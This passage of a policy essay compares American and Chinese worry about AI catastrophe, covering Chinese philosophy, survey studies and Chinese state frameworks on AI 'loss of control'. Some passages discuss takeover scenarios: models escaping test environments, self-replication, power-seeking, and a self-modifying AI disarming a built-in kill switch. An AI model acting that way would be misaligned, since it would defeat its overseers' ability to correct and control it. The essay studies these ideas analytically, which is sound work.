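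Rationalist ideas may have helped to create America's lead in AI research. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get money when few people took the goal seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If he is right, the same ideas led some people to worry about AI and some of those people to build it. Worrying about AI and leading in it would then occur together in America even if neither caused the other.

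The worry also came before the lead in AI research, so the lead cannot have been its original cause. Legg and Altman expressed their worry before their companies had built anything dangerous. People at MIRI and Bostrom's institute had worried for even longer, and neither organization ever built a leading AI system.

| Who | Near the front of AI research? | Close to the rationalists? | Catastrophe worry |
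|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and Bostrom's institute, before 2015 | No | Yes | Strong |
| Leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Strong, though they kept building |
| Geoffrey Hinton at Google, 2023 | Yes | No, but he knew the argument | Strong |
| Yann LeCun at Meta, 2023 | Yes | No, but he knew the argument | Very little |
| Leading Chinese companies, late 2026 | Two to nine months behind | Mostly no | Limited, and mainly about misuse |

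Scientists at frontier AI laboratories evidently do not all worry about catastrophe, and some scientists elsewhere do. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were "preposterously ridiculous". Bengio, who worked at a university rather than a frontier laboratory, sided with Hinton.

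Hinton's change of mind suggests how the two causes might work together. The New Yorker described him talking to Bostrom at a meeting in London in 2015. He already thought that less intelligent beings had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070, and he admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet to give up. By 2023 he had seen Google's language models explain why jokes were funny, and he thought 2070 was much too late. He had long known the argument for worry, but working near the front of the field changed his estimate of the time left. Chan thinks American and Chinese developers differ in that estimate too.

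### A case that could separate the two causes

The most useful case would be a developer that reaches the frontier with few ties to the rationalists. If its engineers became alarmed by their own models before regulators or American news coverage prompted them, leading in research would be the likelier cause of worry. If they stayed calm, the American worry would look much more like a product of rationalist ideas.

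Ties to Western rationalists are no longer easy to rule out at Chinese companies, the obvious place to look for worry that arose independently. *Topology of "China AI"* profiles an engineer known as H, who leads a project at one of China's largest technology companies and debates on LessWrong as part of his daily routine. Chorzempa says that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and hope to reuse American work on alignment. Engineers who use that work will also learn about the fears that motivated it.

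Even at a company without such ties, reaching the frontier might not determine whether people worry about catastrophe, because engineers have to interpret what they see. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident into a story about the approach of AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. When a model escapes its test environment, one team may see an early attempt to evade human control and another a badly built environment.

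New limits on chips may also show whether worry lasts when a company falls behind. Z.ai has reportedly had to postpone releases because it lacks chips. If Tang Jie keeps paying for research on extreme risks while his company falls further behind the Americans, the size of that gap probably doesn't determine his concern.

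## Whether philosophical traditions make countries more or less afraid

Two engineers can see the same model escape its test environment and draw different lessons, perhaps because they inherited different ideas about nature, change and the place of human beings. On this view, Western thought puts humans at the top of creation, so a more intelligent machine looks like a threat to take their place. The machine looks like one more being among many in Chinese thought, which doesn't give humans that position.

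### Why Chinese philosophers might be calm

The fullest version of this argument comes from Bing Song, who directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank. In late 2017 the centre began bringing AI scientists together with philosophers who knew Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. The talks lasted eighteen months, and nine of the resulting essays appeared in English with Song's introduction, *Context and Inquiry* (2021). In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song gives three reasons why talk of existential risk caused much less panic in China than in the West.

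First, none of the three traditions sets humans above the rest of nature. Song traces this to the *Yijing* (*I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*) and its triad of heaven, earth and humanity. People stand between heaven and earth and do well only if they follow the same laws. The Confucian Zhang Zai (1020–1077) called heaven his father, earth his mother, other people his brothers and all other things his companions. Four centuries later, Wang Yangming extended humane concern to plants and even stones. Among the Daoists, Laozi taught that humans take their law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*, or Way. Zhuangzi, in the fourth century BC, wrote that heaven, earth and he had come into being together. Buddhists hold that all sentient beings share the Buddha's nature, and that a human may be reborn as an animal or a spirit.

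Song argues that people who think like this have always believed they share the world with beings more capable than themselves. Daoist religion has many immortals, and these people could see a digital mind as another.

This view might make it easier for people to accept that humans are no longer the dominant species, but it gives no reason to expect humans to survive. Bostrom's comparison with gorillas also treats humans as one animal among others, and he meant it as a warning. Song also admits that human-centred thinking is still common in rapidly industrialising China, and the view can't explain why people who don't hold it are calm about AI.

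Song also thinks the Chinese are more used to change. The *Yijing* describes everything as always turning into something else, which she contrasts with a Western interest in unchanging being. Richard Wilhelm, the German missionary who translated the book, concluded from it that every situation has a way out because every situation is a stage of change. Mencius praised Confucius for fitting his teaching to the times. For Buddhists, the world people perceive is impermanent and partly an illusion, so upheavals in it matter less. These ideas prepare people well for losing a job to a machine. They help less with extinction, because Wilhelm's advice for hard times, to plant the seed of a new situation, only works if people survive.

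Song's last reason is that all three traditions direct moral effort inwards, towards self-restraint and self-examination. Many Chinese philosophers respond to talk of existential risk by asking what is wrong with people. Song blames rivalry, the pursuit of wealth and excessive individualism, and she argues that unethical people won't build an ethical machine. The rationalists would agree that rivalry is dangerous. But in Bostrom's paperclip example, the factory owner can cause a catastrophe without being greedy or cruel, just by giving the machine an imprecise goal, and self-cultivation doesn't teach anyone how to specify a goal.

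Song briefly mentions a simpler reason: many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will surpass humans. That is a forecast about technology, and it could become outdated as quickly as William Wang's technical objections of 2015.

### A companion within nature

In September 2026 Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, gave The New York Times a short version of Song's first reason. As Minval relayed it, she said that Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity, and that everything, including AI, comes from nature, so people see technology more as a companion than as a destructive force. The newspaper contrasted this view with *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a scientist who creates a living being that turns on him, and reported that Chinese researchers find that story alien.

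Song and Liang appeal to the same principle of unity but disagree about whether AI is part of nature. Song writes that AI is not a "natural" development, so respect for nature is a reason to guide it and sometimes to suppress it. Liang sees AI as part of nature, so the same respect is a reason to relax. People therefore can't use the principle to decide how afraid to be until they have decided on other grounds whether AI is natural.

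Liang, who works in AI safety herself, was also explaining other people's calm. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a report published the same month by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but frame and rank them differently.

Chinese literature has its own stories of misbehaving creations. In the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, a craftsman presents King Mu of Zhou with a lifelike mechanical performer that winks at the royal concubines. The furious king blames the craftsman rather than the machine and wants to execute him, but the craftsman saves himself by taking the figure apart. The New York Times imagines a similar response in Beijing today, with officials shutting down a rogue AI and detaining whoever was responsible.

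### Alarm from the same traditions

The philosophers in Song's project disagreed with one another about as much as Western ones do.

| Philosopher | Tradition | View of very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gan Chunsong | Confucian | Horrified that self-aware machines might use their superiority to protect their own interests |
| Li Chenyang | Confucian | Would give AI a place in the moral order as a companion, and a higher one if it can make ethical decisions |
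| Gai Fei | Daoist religion | Welcomes it, conscious or not, as a new class of immortal, the "Digital Celestials" |
| Robin Wang | Daoist philosophy | Opposes it if it alienates people from nature, favours it if it brings them closer to the *dao* |
| Liu Fenghe | Buddhist | Thinks machines can never have a consciousness of their own |

Gai and Wang start from different parts of Daoism. Religious Daoists seek immortality and might accept a machine's help. Daoist philosophers distrust anything that disturbs the natural course of events, and a story in the *Zhuangzi* illustrates this distrust. A gardener is watering his plot with a jar when a disciple of Confucius tells him about a machine that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about the machine, but he says that ingenious machines produce ingenious minds and that he would be ashamed to use it.

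Modern scholars have used the tradition in the same way. *Dominating things without being dominated by objects* (2025), an article in a Korean journal, takes its title from Zhuangzi and interprets his work as a warning that AI will take away people's standing as free agents. Wang and Zhang, in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*, cite the old principle that the Way should govern technique. They want people to assess what AI makes possible before deciding whether to do it.

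Song finds Confucians the most alarmed, because AI and robots could take over duties within the family. A care robot can feed an elderly man and turn him in bed, but Confucius complained that people who fed their parents without reverence treated them no differently from their dogs and horses. Gan also worries about conception and birth, because Confucian ethics begins with the parents a person is born to and extends outwards from them. Technology that replaced natural reproduction would remove that starting point.

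Most of this is not worry about catastrophe, since humanity could survive the end of filial duty. Gan, a Confucian, comes much closer with his fear of self-aware machines. If people can't avoid creating them, he wants the machines to have feelings, especially family affection. The British-born computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested much the same remedy in 2025, saying that AI should have something like a mother's instincts towards humans. There is no sign that either man took the idea from the other.

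### Zhao Tingyang's distant worry

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who also contributed to Song's volume, wants people to stop developing any AI that could reflect on itself. In an April 2018 essay for a Chinese philosophy journal, he had argued that superintelligence should be taken seriously. The essay's title divides the dangers of AI into "near worries" and "distant concerns". These terms come from a saying by Confucius that people who give no thought to what is far away will soon find trouble close at hand.

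The essay reached English readers through Ding, a graduate student at Bostrom's institute. *The Bostrom of China?* lists Zhao's four near-term worries. The first is a paradox about self-driving cars, which Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram towards one person to save several). The second is unemployment, where he thinks Marx failed to foresee high technology. The other two are AI weapons and people becoming estranged from one another.

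Zhao's long-term concern is superintelligence. He developed the argument in a 2022 book, which Zhou reviews in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Present AI is a Turing machine, a device that follows rules step by step. Zhao thinks such a device cannot deal properly with questions about itself or about infinity, but that a "super Turing machine" with free will could. Such a machine could also rewrite its own programs and society's rules to suit its needs. The risk grows if it invents a universal language as flexible as human speech, because it could then use that language to reinterpret and redefine every other program, presumably including any restrictions its makers had written.

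Zhao called the result *biantian*, a "change of heaven", which in everyday Chinese means a change in the weather or a change of regime. He wrote that it would be the irreparable end of humanity, or at least of human history. Yuan (2021) quotes this conclusion to reject it in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*.

He proposed several conditions for safety. One is practically limitless energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that humans and superintelligent machines don't have to compete for resources. Another is a kind of bomb inside the AI that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming.

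Neither cheap energy nor the bomb seems sufficient. A machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would need matter as well as energy, and cheap energy would help it convert the Earth faster. A machine clever enough to rewrite itself would have a reason to disarm the bomb first. The rule behind the bomb would also forbid the work on self-improving AI that Z.ai and other companies have already begun.

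Zhao's political remedy is more original. Since 2005 he has argued for a modern version of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", the ancient Chinese concept of the whole world as a single political order. It would exclude nobody and protect the shared interests of people from many cultures. Zhao believes only such a system could control the capital and power behind AI and use global authority to restrict dangerous activities. Bostrom has a similar idea, since one form of his singleton is a world government strong enough to stop anyone from building something catastrophic. Critics of Zhao's broader theory, such as the political scientist William Callahan, have asked whether it would replace Western domination with Chinese domination.

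Many of the concepts Zhao uses to describe the danger are Western, including Turing's machine, the trolley problem and superintelligence. His point about resources resembles Omohundro's argument. The essay appeared three years after the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book, so we can't infer from its date that he reached his views independently. But his emphasis on self-awareness and free will does not come from Bostrom, and his remedy is distinctly Chinese.

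### What Marxists make of it

Discussions of Chinese tradition tend to leave out Marxism, the official doctrine, which all university students are required to study. Its theory of history, historical materialism, holds that the way a society produces goods shapes its politics and ideas. Applied to AI, this theory implies that the main danger is who owns the machine, and that the machine's own goals hardly matter.

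Yuan, who teaches Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, starts from the claim that AI, unlike humans, has no purposes, creates nothing new and doesn't know what it is doing. Marx wrote that even the worst architect is better than the best bee, because he builds the structure in his head first. Yuan says AI merely carries out instructions, and that AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without knowing it was playing Go. Yuan also cites John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding a word. Yuan concludes that AI is "machine 2.0", a better tool that cannot rule its makers.

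Yuan argues that AI's effect on people depends on who owns it. Under capitalism, he expects AI to put workers out of their jobs and a rich minority to re-engineer their own bodies and genes. Rival capitalist states might also combine AI with nuclear weapons, and humanity could then destroy itself. He considers this danger the real basis for Hawking's warning. Under socialism, he says, the remaining risks would be small and controllable, and China has an unmatched institutional advantage in avoiding the large ones.

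Yuan assumes that people who fear AI must think of it as a superior kind of person, but the rationalists' argument doesn't depend on that belief. His claim that AI cannot invent anything is also hard to reconcile with the neural networks that the Shanghai Innovation Institute's system designed. If the pursuit of profit makes AI dangerous, a consistent Marxist should worry about Chinese AI companies as well as American ones, since they also compete for customers and investors.

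Other Marxist scholars emphasize different points. Liu Haijun (2021), of Tianjin Normal University, uses *Capital* to analyze AI and concludes that AI gives people more wealth and free time but that private ownership turns workers into a "useless class", a phrase best known from Yuval Noah Harari. Liu sees public ownership as the only solution. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), of Nanjing University, treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the Industrial Revolution. They fear a society in which everyone watches everyone else and machines produce meaning automatically.

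Only one of these Marxists asks a question close to Zhao's. In *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Posthuman Civilisation and ChatGPT's Ultimate Question"), Wang Xingfu (2023) asked what would happen if AI gained humanlike consciousness without human limits on memory and endurance, and whether it would dethrone people and take their place. Wang works at Fudan University's centre for the study of foreign Marxism, so the official philosophy evidently doesn't prevent its own specialists from asking such questions.

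### Robots and spirits in Japan

Writers often make a similar argument about Japan. In 2018 Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, published "Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not" in *Wired*. He attributed the difference partly to the animism of Shinto, Japan's native religion, in which spirits can live in rocks, trees and tools. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in the 1970s that robots have the Buddha's nature. In 2015 a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo began holding funerals for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, after the company had stopped repairing the older models.

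Animism is a poor explanation for the timing of Japan's enthusiasm for robots, because animism is ancient and the enthusiasm dates mostly from the decades after the Second World War. Large companies then offered jobs for life, so robots on the assembly line were less of a threat to workers. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), stresses the role of government and industry, which have promoted robots as a way to look after an ageing population without large-scale immigration. Popular stories also helped, though not all of them portrayed robots as friendly. Before Osamu Tezuka created the lovable robot Astro Boy, he drew *Metropolis* (1949), in which an artificial being leads robots in a revolt.

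The Japanese may not even be especially fond of robots. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues (2007) surveyed 467 people from seven countries, using 14 questions about negative attitudes towards robots. Americans had the most positive attitudes, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities of Aibo fans, so the sample was very unrepresentative. Karl MacDorman and colleagues (2009), in *Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?*, tested academics at one American and one Japanese university with a method designed to reveal associations people may not admit to. Both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

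Even if Japanese people really are fond of robot dogs, that would be little evidence of how they view superintelligence. Japan has organisations that work on catastrophic AI risk, and their staff may like robot dogs as much as other people do.

### What experiments have found

Newer experiments do show cultural differences in how people respond to AI. Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, asked 675 students to imagine a conversation with a chatbot or a person. Relative to talking with a person, students with an East Asian background expected to enjoy talking with the chatbot more than students with a European background did. They were also more comfortable with someone else befriending a chatbot. The researchers found a similar pattern among 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. East Asian participants' greater tendency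 to see human qualities in technology statistically accounted for the difference.

Xiao Ge and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, found that Chinese participants cared less about controlling AI than European Americans did, and more about feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled both groups. The Chinese responses roughly fit Liang's remark about companions.

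Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2025) had people in Japan and the United States play games for money in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit the partner's trust. Americans exploited AI partners more than human ones, while Japanese participants treated the two much more alike. But Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) found less acceptance of machines at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that has a robot preacher. In a survey of 398 visitors, those who had heard the robot rated their preacher less credible and donated less than those who had heard a human priest. An experiment with 239 people at a Daoist temple in Singapore gave similar results. These findings are some evidence against the idea that belief in the equality of all beings makes people welcome machines, since that effect should be easiest to see in a temple.

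In the broadest comparison of fear, Mengchen Dong and colleagues (2024) asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, carers, religious workers and journalists. Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and among the lowest in China, Japan and Turkey. China and Japan fit Song's account, but India does not, even though Buddhism began there and most Indians follow a religion with many gods and rebirth between species. Saudi Arabia and Turkey are both mostly Muslim but were at opposite ends of the range.

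None of these studies measured worry about AI catastrophe. Someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot and still think its successors may kill everyone. Fondness for machines could even increase the danger by making people easier for a machine to persuade.

The national comparisons also can't separate the effect of philosophy from the effects of income, schooling or experience with AI products, and researchers can't randomly assign children to a Confucian or Christian upbringing. They could, however, randomly assign people to read either Zhang Zai or a neutral text before judging a story about a machine that escapes. That would at least show whether such ideas have any immediate effect on fear.

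### Ancient books and recent moods

The *Yijing* is roughly three thousand years old, so it can't explain on its own why Chinese opinion about AI has been changing within a few years. A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* describes new public anxiety about biased algorithms, lost jobs and AI that ends up dominating humans. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) warned that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could have catastrophic consequences. In September, the same state newspaper described American proposals for a slowdown as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, CNA reported.

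Recent history explains Chinese optimism at least as well as philosophy does. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* relates it to four decades in which China's economy grew about a hundredfold and most people's homes, healthcare and transport improved. It also describes an older hope that technology would save the nation. Around 1900, when foreign powers were carving up the country, many intellectuals blamed Chinese culture. The reformer Kang Youwei disagreed: "Why Europe is strong and China is weak has nothing to do with philosophy." He thought China needed machines, industry and a navy. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* also links the optimism to anxiety. Kang's contemporaries were anxious about the future too, although they knew the classics far better than today's engineers do.

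A further difficulty is that philosophers who agree about the danger can react in opposite ways. Han Shuifa (2019), of Peking University, writes that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humans. He stays optimistic because he expects people to direct their own evolution and become more intelligent too. Zhao sees much the same threat and wants research on self-reflective machines to stop.

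Commentators can also too easily find a tradition to fit a result they already know. If the Chinese had been terrified of AI and the Americans relaxed, commentators could have explained Chinese fear by the Daoist gardener and Confucian respect for the natural order. They could have explained American calm by the Book of Genesis, in which God gives humans dominion over the Earth, and by the Christian belief that no machine can have a soul. The actual result doesn't support an explanation that would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

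Defenders can make a more modest claim, that tradition filters ideas from elsewhere. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett described this kind of filtering in *Remembering* (1932). He had people in England read a Native American ghost story and retell it from memory. They left out the parts that made little sense to them and turned canoes into boats. On this view, Chinese readers received the worry from abroad or reached it themselves, then reshaped it to fit what they already believed.

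Several Chinese texts follow this pattern. Chen Yun (2025) discusses superalignment and effective accelerationism, a Western movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, and offers Eastern wisdom to balance modern anxiety. Liu and colleagues tied Bostrom's scheme to consciousness. Zhao combined Turing with *tianxia*. Official language is similar. In *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, Di Toro (2026) finds "human–computer harmony and friendliness" in China's 2021 ethical norms. She also notes that European guidelines give human beings a moral "status of primacy", which a Chinese position paper on AI ethics never mentions.

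The filter explains how people describe and rank the dangers better than it explains how many people are afraid, which fits Tse's observation about the experts. However, it is hard to identify from vocabulary alone. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, also predict that humans and AI could live together in harmony, but argue for this from evolution and game theory. Di Toro adds that Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, so a Chinese scholar's filter may be partly Western.

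What readers and editors leave out should be more revealing, as it was in Bartlett's experiment. The clearest examples so far are the changes Duff found in Chinese versions of Dario Amodei's essay. Those changes concerned the Communist Party, not humanity's place in nature.

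## What the Chinese state means by losing control of AI

Chinese officials have insisted for years that AI must stay under control, which can mean several things. A machine might escape all human control, as the rationalists fear. People might use AI to spread what the Communist Party wants to suppress. Or China might come to depend on technology that a foreign government can switch off. If official documents draw on the rationalists' argument, a few philosophers and bloggers have influenced one of the world's most powerful governments, but if they express an older concern with order, much of the resemblance is only in the wording.

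### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for seat belt and for the Ministry of State Security, the agency that hunts foreign spies. English translators have to choose between the two meanings, and they aren't always consistent. The *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists risks and remedies and was written by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its English version translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the principles, which call for "equal emphasis on development and security".

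Xi Jinping has broadened the meaning of *anquan* further. Since 2014 he has promoted a doctrine of comprehensive national security that covers food, culture and the internet as well as borders. Its foundation is political security, meaning the Party's hold on power. Under this doctrine, it is an *anquan* problem if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or if it describes the Tiananmen protests of 1989.

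"Controllable" is ambiguous too. In the mid-2010s, regulators told Chinese banks to buy "secure and controllable" computers, largely because they worried about foreign back doors. When Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, he may not have been thinking of AI escaping human control.

The phrase for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is no more precise. Researchers at Tsinghua's CISS looked for a definition specific to AI in the Chinese literature and found none. Their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) therefore uses the everyday meaning, which applies equally to a skidding lorry. In that sense, either a thing stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it.

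Official writers use "loss of control" (*shikong*) for quite different events. In one passage of the 2024 framework, it describes systems that fail because of misuse or an outside attack. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 version also refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that terrorists learn how to make them. AI escaping human control appears in separate passages. Counting every use of *shikong* in Chinese documents would therefore greatly overstate the state's interest in runaway AI.

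### Rules for content

Between 2021 and 2023, China introduced binding rules for three kinds of AI. It began with recommendation algorithms, which choose the next video or news story, and told companies to use them to promote mainstream values. Rules for deepfakes followed in 2022 and required labels on synthetic images and sound. The 2023 rules required generative AI providers to assess their systems before offering them to the public. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the immediate priority throughout was content security, or keeping AI output politically and socially acceptable.

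A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what an *anquan* test involves. According to China Media Project, developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The questions cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. The project's researcher, Alex Colville, asked three Chinese models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two named no programmes and praised the government's work instead.

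The drafters also knew about the danger of AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. A forerunner of this standard, which TC260 issued in February 2024, asked providers to be cautious about such AI in its general remarks, but its detailed requirements dealt mostly with data and content.

Colville's warning about false common ground is right about the Party's priorities. They can be explained without Bostrom, because the Party was censoring the internet long before chatbots existed. But a government that cares most about keeping chatbots obedient can also worry about AI that people can't control. Following the Chinese government's wording over time helps show whether it does.

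### From the 2021 norms to Xi's speech

In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry, chaired by the Tsinghua public policy professor Xue Lan, published ethical norms for AI. The norms allow people to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. They also include a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Most of this reads like consumer protection. The phrase about human control could cover a superintelligence, but it could also have come from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats had been discussing human control since 2014.

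Some Chinese experts were already considering longer-term risks. The Beijing AI Principles, which Yi Zeng helped write in 2019, encouraged continuous research on the risks of general intelligence and superintelligence. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute had published similar principles, with a section on long-term dangers.

The first Chinese framework to describe a takeover came out on 9 September 2024. It lists 26 risks, beginning with algorithms that nobody can explain. The last is that AI might one day gain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The Chinese heading for this risk uses *tuoli kongzhi* ("break free of control"), the words Liu Liyuan had used in 2015 for Hawking's warning. These are ordinary words, so the match does not show a connection between the two.

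TC260 grouped this danger with discrimination and the disruption of traditional society, under "ethical risks". The technical remedies for the group are very mild. Developers should filter training data to prevent discrimination, and systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. Neither measure would stop a machine from copying itself. The drafters seem to have known they should list the danger, but not to have thought much about how to address it.

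Version 2.0, released a year later on 15 September 2025, added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before it starts gathering resources. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first. The remedies Sheehan and Singer found include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

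Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in policy thinking. In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, which China Daily reported, he wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. This is his interpretation of the framework, however, and his laboratory works closely with Concordia.

China followed in May 2026 with rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. NDTV reports that the rules require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper behaviour. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to users.

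In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Nearly the same words appear in the 2021 norms and in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xi also asked for attention to "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks, which are categories from the 2025 framework, so he was using the experts' terms within ten months. But because the speech repeated an official formula, it is poor evidence of what he privately expects machines to do.

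### The takeover scenario, item by item

The frameworks' scenario is specific enough to compare with the Western argument.

| Item | In the Western discussion | Other possible sources | Could Chinese drafters have reinvented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining outside resources | Omohundro and Bostrom expect it of almost any capable machine | Biology, the history of empires | Quite likely |
| Self-replication | Laboratories tested for it from 2023, and scientists made it a "red line" in 2024 | Von Neumann's self-copying automata, computer viruses | Very likely |
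| Becoming self-aware | Rationalists consider it irrelevant to the danger | Films, Chinese philosophers and engineers | Yes, and it did not come from the rationalists |
| Seeking power | Omohundro and Bostrom again, and another red line of 2024 | Ordinary politics | Quite likely |
| Taking control from humans | The conclusion of the whole argument | Butler, Čapek | Almost certainly |
| A sudden leap in intelligence | Good's intelligence explosion, Bostrom's fast takeoff | Surprise at new models, Marxist philosophy | Less likely |

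Someone working alone seems more likely to think of any one of resources, replication and power than of all three. If the chance of thinking of each were one in two, the chance of thinking of all three would be one in eight if the ideas were unrelated, and one in two if having one always led to the others. The real figure would fall between these, because anyone who imagines a machine breaking free will soon wonder where it would go and what it would need to keep running. The combination is therefore moderate evidence of borrowing.

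I think the drafters probably took self-replication and power-seeking from the Beijing dialogue or from the Western safety tests behind it. The dates support this, since scientists at the dialogue had drawn red lines against both six months before the first framework. Some of the Chinese participants also advise the government.

It is harder to tell where the idea of a leap came from. Chinese students learn from Engels that a gradual change in quantity can suddenly become a change in quality, as when water turns to steam, so a Marxist official would find the idea natural. The drafters had also just seen a year of faster AI progress than many people expected. But Bostrom's book describes the same sequence, a leap followed by a grab for resources, and the Chinese writers of the 2010s had shown little sign of working it out for themselves.

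The drafters' 2024 scenario doesn't explain why a machine would seek resources or power. It omits instrumental convergence, the rationalists' explanation, and instead includes self-awareness, which Liu and colleagues had also stressed in 2021. It looks as though someone borrowed a list of warning signs and added the sign that seemed most natural in China, without adopting the theory that connects them.

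### How a foreign debate becomes policy

The way China makes policy meant that officials could adopt a list without the theory behind it. Matt Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), compares the process to a funnel. A real problem enters at the top, and Party ideology narrows the acceptable answers. Professors, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue about those answers in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", before ministries write the final text. Many of the scholars follow foreign debates closely and offer officials the parts that suit the Party's priorities.

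In 2019 a Chinese face-swapping app called Zao caused a public outcry. Foreign writers already called the technology "deepfakes", but researchers at Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, preferred "deep synthesis", which sounded less sinister. Regulators used the term "deep synthesis" in the name of their 2022 rules.

The debate about catastrophe took a similar route. Tsinghua's school of public policy published a full Chinese translation of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warns of "an irreversible loss of human control". The school's introduction gives the Tsinghua posts of three co-authors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan. Officials who read the translation were warned partly by their own advisers. In December 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry,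 wrote that its report on AI risk had drawn widely on international experience.

Ideas lose their attribution when they are absorbed into official documents. Liu and colleagues cited Bostrom in footnotes, but a standards committee's list of risks rarely has any, and an official gains nothing by crediting an Oxford philosopher. The absence of rationalist names from the frameworks is therefore very weak evidence about where their ideas came from.

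People disagree about how much influence scholars have. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, argues that academic debate has had limited effect on policymaking and that the government has grown more cautious about new laws. Neither version of the framework is binding, which fits this description. Scholars can presumably get a paragraph into a technical document far more easily than into a law.

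Some scholars also start from Chinese political concepts. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, begins with "bottom-line thinking", Xi's term for preparing for the worst. Weng argues that AI could cause an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The argument does not assume superintelligence. It is good evidence that a Chinese writer can reach a concern about AI disaster from Party doctrine, though such an accident would be far less severe than human extinction.

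### From Bletchley to Paris

The best-documented case of an idea entering Chinese policy is China's AI safety institute. It began with a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Britain focused the summit on the most serious risks from the most advanced AI, and invited China despite strong objections at home. The summit's declaration acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced the first two government AI safety institutes there.

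Rationalist ideas had some influence on those institutes. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment for years and wrote often on the rationalists' forums, became head of AI safety at the American one in April 2024. A Chinese official who copied the institutes may not have known that people close to the rationalists had helped to build them.

Four people did much of the work in China. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, had scientific prestige and a public letter of praise from Xi. He told the World AI Conference in 2024, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue Lan advised the State Council, China's cabinet, and led a Tsinghua institute on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, ran CISS and had written principles for "controllable" AI in 2019. Yi Zeng had the most experience at the UN.

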